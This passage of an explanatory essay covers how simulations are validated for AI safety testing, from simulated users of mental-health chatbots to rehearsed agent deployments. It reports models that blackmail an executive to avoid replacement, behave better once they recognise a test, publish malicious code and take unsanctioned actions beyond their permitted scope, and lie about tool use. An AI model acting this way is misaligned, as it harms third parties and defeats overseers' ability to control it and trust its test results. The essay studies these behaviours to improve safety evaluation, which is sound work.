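With groups this small, chance could produce a gap of several points, so the exact order means little. The difference between the two American dialects is better established. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6 percent of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 percent. The first group was White and the second Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups.

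Even these studies don't have perfect ground truth. The human participants were acting out instructions, and might have been less patient with an order of their own. The automatic check of success also requires an exact final state in a database. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants considered the agent successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed this check.

### A gap on ordinary tasks is not a minimum

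The gap may be at least as large in a crisis, though this shouldn't be assumed. Shame and fear give people reasons to hide suicidal thoughts that don't apply to a late parcel. An LLM that gives an order number too readily when playing a customer may well also reveal despair too readily when playing someone in crisis. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that differences in personal style and culture could matter more in health care, but say this needs testing.

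But the gap could be smaller for some measures. A chatbot that displays a crisis number whenever anybody mentions suicide will do so equally often for real and simulated users who mention it, however badly the simulated ones imitate people in other ways. The gap could be far larger than the 14 points in Zhou and colleagues' study if the measure is whether the chatbot notices indirect hints. It could also reverse, as it did with the LLMs trained to imitate people. The ordinary studies give good reason to suspect that simulated users are too open and patient, but we can't use them to correct for the gap in a crisis or to set a lower limit on it. Zhou and colleagues say that clinical conversations need their own comparison with people.

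### Testing the simulator on a worse chatbot

Developers want to know how people would respond to a chatbot that nobody has used yet, and it may be worse than the current one. A simulator fitted to existing conversations may have learned only how users respond to the existing chatbot. Meshi and colleagues, who work at Google, check for this with a method they call counterfactual validation:

1. Randomly assign real users to a good system or a bad one.
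2. Fit the simulator only to conversations with the good system.
3. Let it talk to the bad system.
4. Compare the change in its behaviour with the change among real users.

The researchers collected 4,146 conversations from 897 people shopping for clothes. They gave about a fifth of the tasks to an assistant designed to be confusing and unhelpful, with a poor product search. Participants rated their own frustration at an average of 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one.

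The researchers fitted one simulator by training an LLM on people's conversations with the good assistant, and another by showing an LLM three similar conversations from that set at each turn. Both responded to the bad assistant much as people had. They seemed more frustrated, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations. An LLM given only written instructions adapted less realistically. Like testing CESM2 on the ice age, this is a held-out test under changed conditions, which is more demanding than holding back some conversations with the same assistant.

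The successful simulators still didn't write like people. A classifier trained to tell human conversations from simulated ones was right 99 percent of the time, and even a simple count of words and word pairs was right 92 percent of the time. A simulator can therefore respond to a change in roughly the right way while remaining easy to recognise. (An LLM without special training was right only 57 percent of the time.)

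Fitting simulators to real messages can also make their style more realistic at the expense of their meaning. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, trained three small LLMs to predict people's comments. In English, training brought the predictions closer to the real comments in both wording and meaning. In Luxembourgish, it made their length more realistic but moved their meaning further from the real comments. Someone who checked only the style would have missed this overfitting to observables and thought the training had worked.

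Counterfactual validation also requires real conversations with the bad system. A bad shopping assistant only wastes people's time, but researchers can't assign suicidal people to a careless chatbot. Developers could instead use old conversations with a chatbot they have since replaced. They would fit the simulator to users of the new version and test whether it reproduces how people responded to the old one. This would expose nobody to new harm, but without random assignment the two groups of users might differ for reasons other than the chatbot.

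### Evidence that researchers can collect safely

Conversation logs show what real users write. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. The users had agreed to share them without identifying details. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. An LLM flagged 800 conversations for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's separate safety system had already detected 456 of these, and psychologists read the other 344. They judged that 80 involved such risks, and Ash had provided crisis resources in 77 of those. The other three concerned self-harm, not suicide.

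Three failures in 20,000 conversations is a rate of 0.015 percent, but Stamatis and colleagues call this a lower bound because the psychologists didn't read conversations that the LLM had missed. The LLM examined each conversation four times. In the first 10,000 conversations, the psychologists reviewed undetected cases that the LLM had flagged at least once, and found all three failures. In the second 10,000, they reviewed only cases flagged at least three times, so finding no failures there is weaker evidence that there were none.

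Stamatis and colleagues contrast these results with much higher failure rates on published tests, where Ash gave unsuitable answers to between 0.4 and 11.3 percent of the initial questions about suicide and self-harm. The comparison doesn't show that the tests exaggerate the danger, because they contained only questions on these subjects and left out Ash's separate safety system. One test also counted a direct answer to a factual question about suicide rates as a failure.

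The logs are more useful for finding behaviour that test designers might not imagine. One user invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the strength of the urge. The safety system missed later messages written only in the code, but Ash interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources. Developers could add such users to their simulations. They can't learn from the logs what happened after the conversation, or how the same person would have responded to a different chatbot.

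Trained actors can be guarded, irritable or inconsistent in ways that are difficult for LLMs. Belli and colleagues decided against using people to play the users because it raises ethical questions, costs too much and can't keep up with new chatbots. Those are good reasons not to use actors for every test, but a few dozen conversations with them could still reveal where the simulated users are too cooperative. But actors know that the danger isn't real, as Slater's participants did in virtual reality. They can show how a chatbot handles a guarded person, but not whether its reply would have stopped someone from attempting suicide.

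Clinicians can judge whether a reply follows good practice, though their experience comes from patients who reached a clinic. Researchers could also study people with milder problems, such as stress or low mood, who talk to a chatbot under supervision and report how they feel. Differences between the responses of simulated users and these volunteers would count against the simulator. Even if the responses matched, researchers would still have to extrapolate to people in crisis, just as Burger had to extrapolate how his participants would behave above 150 volts.

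None of these methods shows how a suicidal person changes over weeks of using a chatbot, and VERA-MH starts every conversation without memory of earlier ones. Belli and colleagues point out that a reply can be safe once but harmful when the chatbot repeats it throughout a conversation. Harm could also build up over many conversations that each score well, for example if a lonely user gradually stopped talking to friends. This matters even more for delusions, because the danger is that a chatbot's replies will strengthen a belief over time.

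If a developer writes a persona who has talked to the chatbot every night for six weeks and no longer sees any friends, the developer has assumed the effect that the test is meant to measure. Letting the LLM that plays the persona remember six weeks of simulated conversations would avoid this, but any change in the persona would then be the LLM's prediction. Researchers could check that prediction in a supervised trial with volunteers at low risk. They would have to step in if a volunteer became suicidal, so the trial could not show what happens when a suicidal person keeps using the chatbot alone.

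## Rehearsing an AI system's deployment before release

VERA-MH simulates only the person talking to the chatbot. Developers also test AI agents in wholly artificial surroundings, with invented colleagues, emails, files and websites, so that only the AI is real. The target quantity is how often it would do serious harm in use, and nobody can measure that by letting the harm happen. (Developers call a trained LLM a model, so in this field the model is the thing under test, not the simulation.)

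An AI model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Most simulations don't have this source of error. A river, for example, flows the same way whether or not a hydrologist is studying it.

### How testers build a scenario

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email. In the main version, the instructions gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests. The emails revealed that the company was changing direction and that an executive called Kyle was about to replace the model and was having an affair.

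The researchers then ruled out the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also kept rewriting the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. In the finished scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict over goals, no model used blackmail.

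This shows that the models were capable of blackmail, and that the threat or the conflict set it off. It doesn't show how often they would blackmail anybody in a real office. For each kind of situation,

rate of harm in use = how often the situation arises × how often the model does harm in it

The scenario measures only the second factor, and the researchers designed it to make that factor high. At a blackmail rate of 96 percent, there would be about one case per million uses if real users created such a situation once in a million uses, and about a hundred if they created it once in ten thousand. Anthropic adds that putting all the important facts side by side may have nudged the models into using them. In a 2026 update, Anthropic describes four more failures in simulations of this kind as early warning signs, not real incidents.

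### When a model recognises the test

To test whether recognizing an evaluation affected Claude Opus 4's behavior, Anthropic added a notice telling the model that it was either in an evaluation or in real use and should first work out which. In 500 runs, the model concluded that it was in an evaluation 64.8 percent of the time and in real use 21.4 percent of the time, and abstained in the rest. It blackmailed Kyle in 6.5 percent of the runs it called an evaluation and in 55.1 percent of those it called real.

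A tester who pooled those two groups would report a rate of about 19 percent, a third of the rate in the runs where the model called the situation real. But the researchers did not assign the model's conclusion at random, so whatever led it to call the situation real in some runs may also have made blackmail more likely. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so Anthropic says it can't be sure what the difference means.

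Researchers at OpenAI measured recognition more broadly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took transcripts of GPT-5.2 from real use and from several standard tests. They showed each transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for remarks about being in a safety test, and more generally for thoughts about how somebody would oversee or grade it. The tests of scheming look for models that secretly pursue their own aims, and those of reward hacking for models that get a good score without doing the task properly. All figures are percentages of transcripts:

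| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Reasoning considers the overseers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real use | 5.4 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99 | 26.8 | 61.9 |
| Tests of reward hacking | 100 | 1.2 | 76.0 |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100 | 0 | 29.1 |
| Real conversations replayed | 5.1 | 0.007 | 0.08 |

The copy relied mostly on obvious formatting clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of its mistakes on real use involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

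The first two columns measure different things. GPT-5.2 could identify every reward-hacking test when asked, but it mentioned a safety test in only 1.2 percent of them. A tester can't assume that recognition had no effect in the other 98.8 percent, because a model may respond to a clue without writing about it.

### Real systems treated as simulated

The blackmail study suggests that recognition makes a model look safer than it is. The opposite error also occurred in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target's computer. According to the prompts, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.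 In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. At the time, it described them as closer to operational failures because the models had kept calling the internet a simulation in their reasoning. By September, the company concluded that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from what it wrote.

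Two experiments changed the model's view. In the first, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the incident, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1 percent of its actions.

The researchers then edited the evidence the model had seen and replayed the run many times from just before it committed to publishing the package. With stronger signs of a real system, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. It still went ahead in about 45 percent of replays, with or without the stronger signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet reliably stopped the model from going ahead.

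Unlike the blackmail comparison, this was an intervention, so it is better evidence about cause. It suggests that a model's remarks about whether its situation is real can change greatly without changing its conduct. Sorting test runs by those remarks may therefore not show how the model would act outside a test. Claude Opus 4.7 acknowledged that its target was a real company, and its behavior depended on whether it had permission. Evidence that the company had existed for years hardly changed how often the model engaged the target (67 percent of replays against 69), but a banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23 percent.

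The runs in these incidents also lasted far longer than most tests, with about 10 to 34 hours of active work each. When the researchers inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40 percent if three more of its own steps came after the reminder. A short test that starts from scratch could easily miss this drop.

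Anthropic's pre-release checks had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. The company has since built one in simulation. In that exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1.

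Anthropic advises caution about these rates because the LLM that runs the exercise tries to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in practice. A more basic problem is that a model is correct when it calls the exercise a simulation. The newer models did severe harm only in runs where they had said the surroundings were fake. The exercise can't show whether they would stop if the systems were real or would call real systems fake too, as Mythos 5 did.

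Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of an exercise with deliberate internet access, with effects on real people and organisations. The exercise was run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Repeating the exercise won't show which explanation is right, because both predict good behaviour in it, but a test that the models can't distinguish from ordinary use might.

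### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's method comes close to that for ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues describe it in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off just after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have another LLM grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and search them for new kinds.
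5. Use the share of bad replies as a forecast. After release, apply the same grading to real replies and compare.

The replays use real users' messages in their natural proportions, so the method estimates both factors in the rate of harm at once. GPT-5.2 also showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in the replays as in real use.

The researchers forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies:

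| Kind of misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21 and predicted a fall when the behavior became more common. Assuming no change from the previous model would have been wrong by a factor of only three.

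Across three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, so a forecaster who knew only which kinds were common would also score well. For GPT-5.4, the replays gave better forecasts than an assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 kinds, but were no better on the average score that the researchers had chosen in advance. They were more useful where rates had changed, giving the better forecast for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

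OpenAI's older method tests each new model on prompts that had led to unwanted responses from earlier models. The replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 shifts of that size in disallowed content, such as hate or harassment, while the older method correctly predicted 7.

These forecasts are the closest thing to a held-out test of a simulated deployment, though an imperfect one. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they looked at the outcomes. These revised forecasts came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release the model. The first forecasts beat the older method on 7 of 9 kinds of disallowed content, a result that chance could explain. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two errors in the figures used for comparison,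 and correcting them made the replays look worse. The researchers published the results from every stage.

To find the cause of the largest errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The replays should have reproduced the model's actual rates, but they didn't because they ran on different software from the public service. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers have since fixed the software difference, which they could measure only because the model was already in use.

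Accurate forecasts still wouldn't show that the grading is right. The same LLM grades the replies before and after release, so any deception it can't detect will be missing from both counts, and the counts will still agree. The main study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and OpenAI's coding agent. It replayed only one reply at a time, so it couldn't show how a user and a new model would influence each other. Old conversations also won't include any new uses people find for the new model.

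Agents are harder to replay, because they edit files and send requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another LLM to imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original record, a copy of the code from that time, past responses from similar tools and read-only access to some services. A third LLM then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, compared with 11.6 percent when the imitating LLM lacked those aids. GPT-5.4's replays of its own coding sessions provide better evidence, with rates of misbehaviour similar to those in the real sessions.

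Outsiders don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection made in 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. This loss of accuracy is tolerable for a rough independent check.

### How much a clean record can prove

The worst failures may be too rare to appear in any test. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* in each run. The chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 independent runs is

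(1 − *p*)^10,000

If a system's failure rate is 3 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 runs is about 5 percent. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. This upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of runs. But a rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. To bring the limit down to one failure in 100 million uses, the tester would need 300 million runs without a failure. Even then, the limit would hold only if the runs resembled real use and the grader missed no failures.

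OpenAI's researchers searched about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 divided by 700,000, or about 0.4 per 100,000, on the rate of any new kind. The researchers claimed only that no new kind was more common than about 2.9 per 100,000. Their limit is higher because they assumed that the search would reliably detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new kinds. At 2.9 per 100,000, a new kind would appear about 20 times on average in the sample, with a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The chance of missing any of ten such kinds is therefore at most 5 percent. A kind this common would still appear about 2,900 times in 100 million replies.

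Testers can find rarer failures by sampling more heavily where they expect trouble and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a failure occurs only in conversations about running a company's servers, which make up one conversation in 1,000. If a tester replays 100,000 of these and finds ten failures, the estimated rate is 1 in 10,000 among them and 1 in 10 million overall. A random sample of a million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of containing even one failure. But the tester has to know where to look, and the estimate will miss any failures elsewhere.

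Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from failures that haven't happened yet. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible text, so a tester can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is without waiting for the model to write it. The researchers estimated this probability for each of many test prompts and concentrated on the most dangerous ones. As the number of prompts, *n*, grows, the highest probability among them, *p*, tends to follow a straight line on a suitable scale:

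log(−log *p*) = *a* − *b* × log *n*

The tester estimates *a* and *b* from the worst prompts in the test and extends the line. In this invented example, the highest probability is 1 in 10⁸ among 100 prompts and 1 in 10⁶ among 1,000. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and on a straight line it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
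| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (tested) | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

Running each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have produced no failures and revealed nothing about this trend. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, for behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry.

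The line describes more prompts of the same kind, so it can't be used to predict what happens when users gain a new tool or start asking for something else. Using it also assumes that the worst prompts beyond the test follow the same pattern as those inside it. The line is a much better basis for prediction than a count of zero alone, but it is still an extrapolation, like O'Hagan's predictions at high effort.

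### Training on cases like the test

A developer who finds a failure will want to train it away, and the test may then stop being informative. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) tried this with the blackmail scenario and two others, in which a model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs on average. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on examples of an AI resisting the temptation, which lowered the rate to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1 percent.

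This training did not reduce what the researchers call misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions) in separate automated audits, which covered other kinds of misbehaviour. This is overfitting to observables, and the same objection applies to a climate model tuned to past warming.

In another set of training examples, which looked much less like the test, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. These examples improved the test score just as much with about 1/28 as much text, and the model trained on them also did best on an audit. The original test scores alone couldn't have shown which of the two models had improved more generally. Because the audits are also simulations, they can show that an improvement extends beyond the training examples, but not that it extends to real use.

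Anthropic used this kind of evidence when it chose between two versions of Mythos 5. The first had practised on impossible tasks where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. The second, trained without these tasks, did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs, and the tests did not show how much it would matter. Employees found the second version much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake and thinks their absence probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

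### What Anthropic's risk report could rule out

Developers have to combine such evidence to judge whether a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low. One of its central claims is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without the company knowing. It supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments on models deliberately trained to be bad, and tests of the current models. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

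METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards or the training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

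In the weapons laboratories' terms, the margin here comes mostly from what the models can't yet do, so it will shrink as they improve. The uncertainty about how they would tend to behave will shrink only if the tests get better.

Researchers can partly answer METR's doubt about detection by running a test on a model they know is bad, much as modellers check a calibration procedure on data with known parameters. Anthropic did this with a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. None of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked the site, but a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38 percent of runs. The test can therefore catch at least one kind of bad model that researchers already know how to make.
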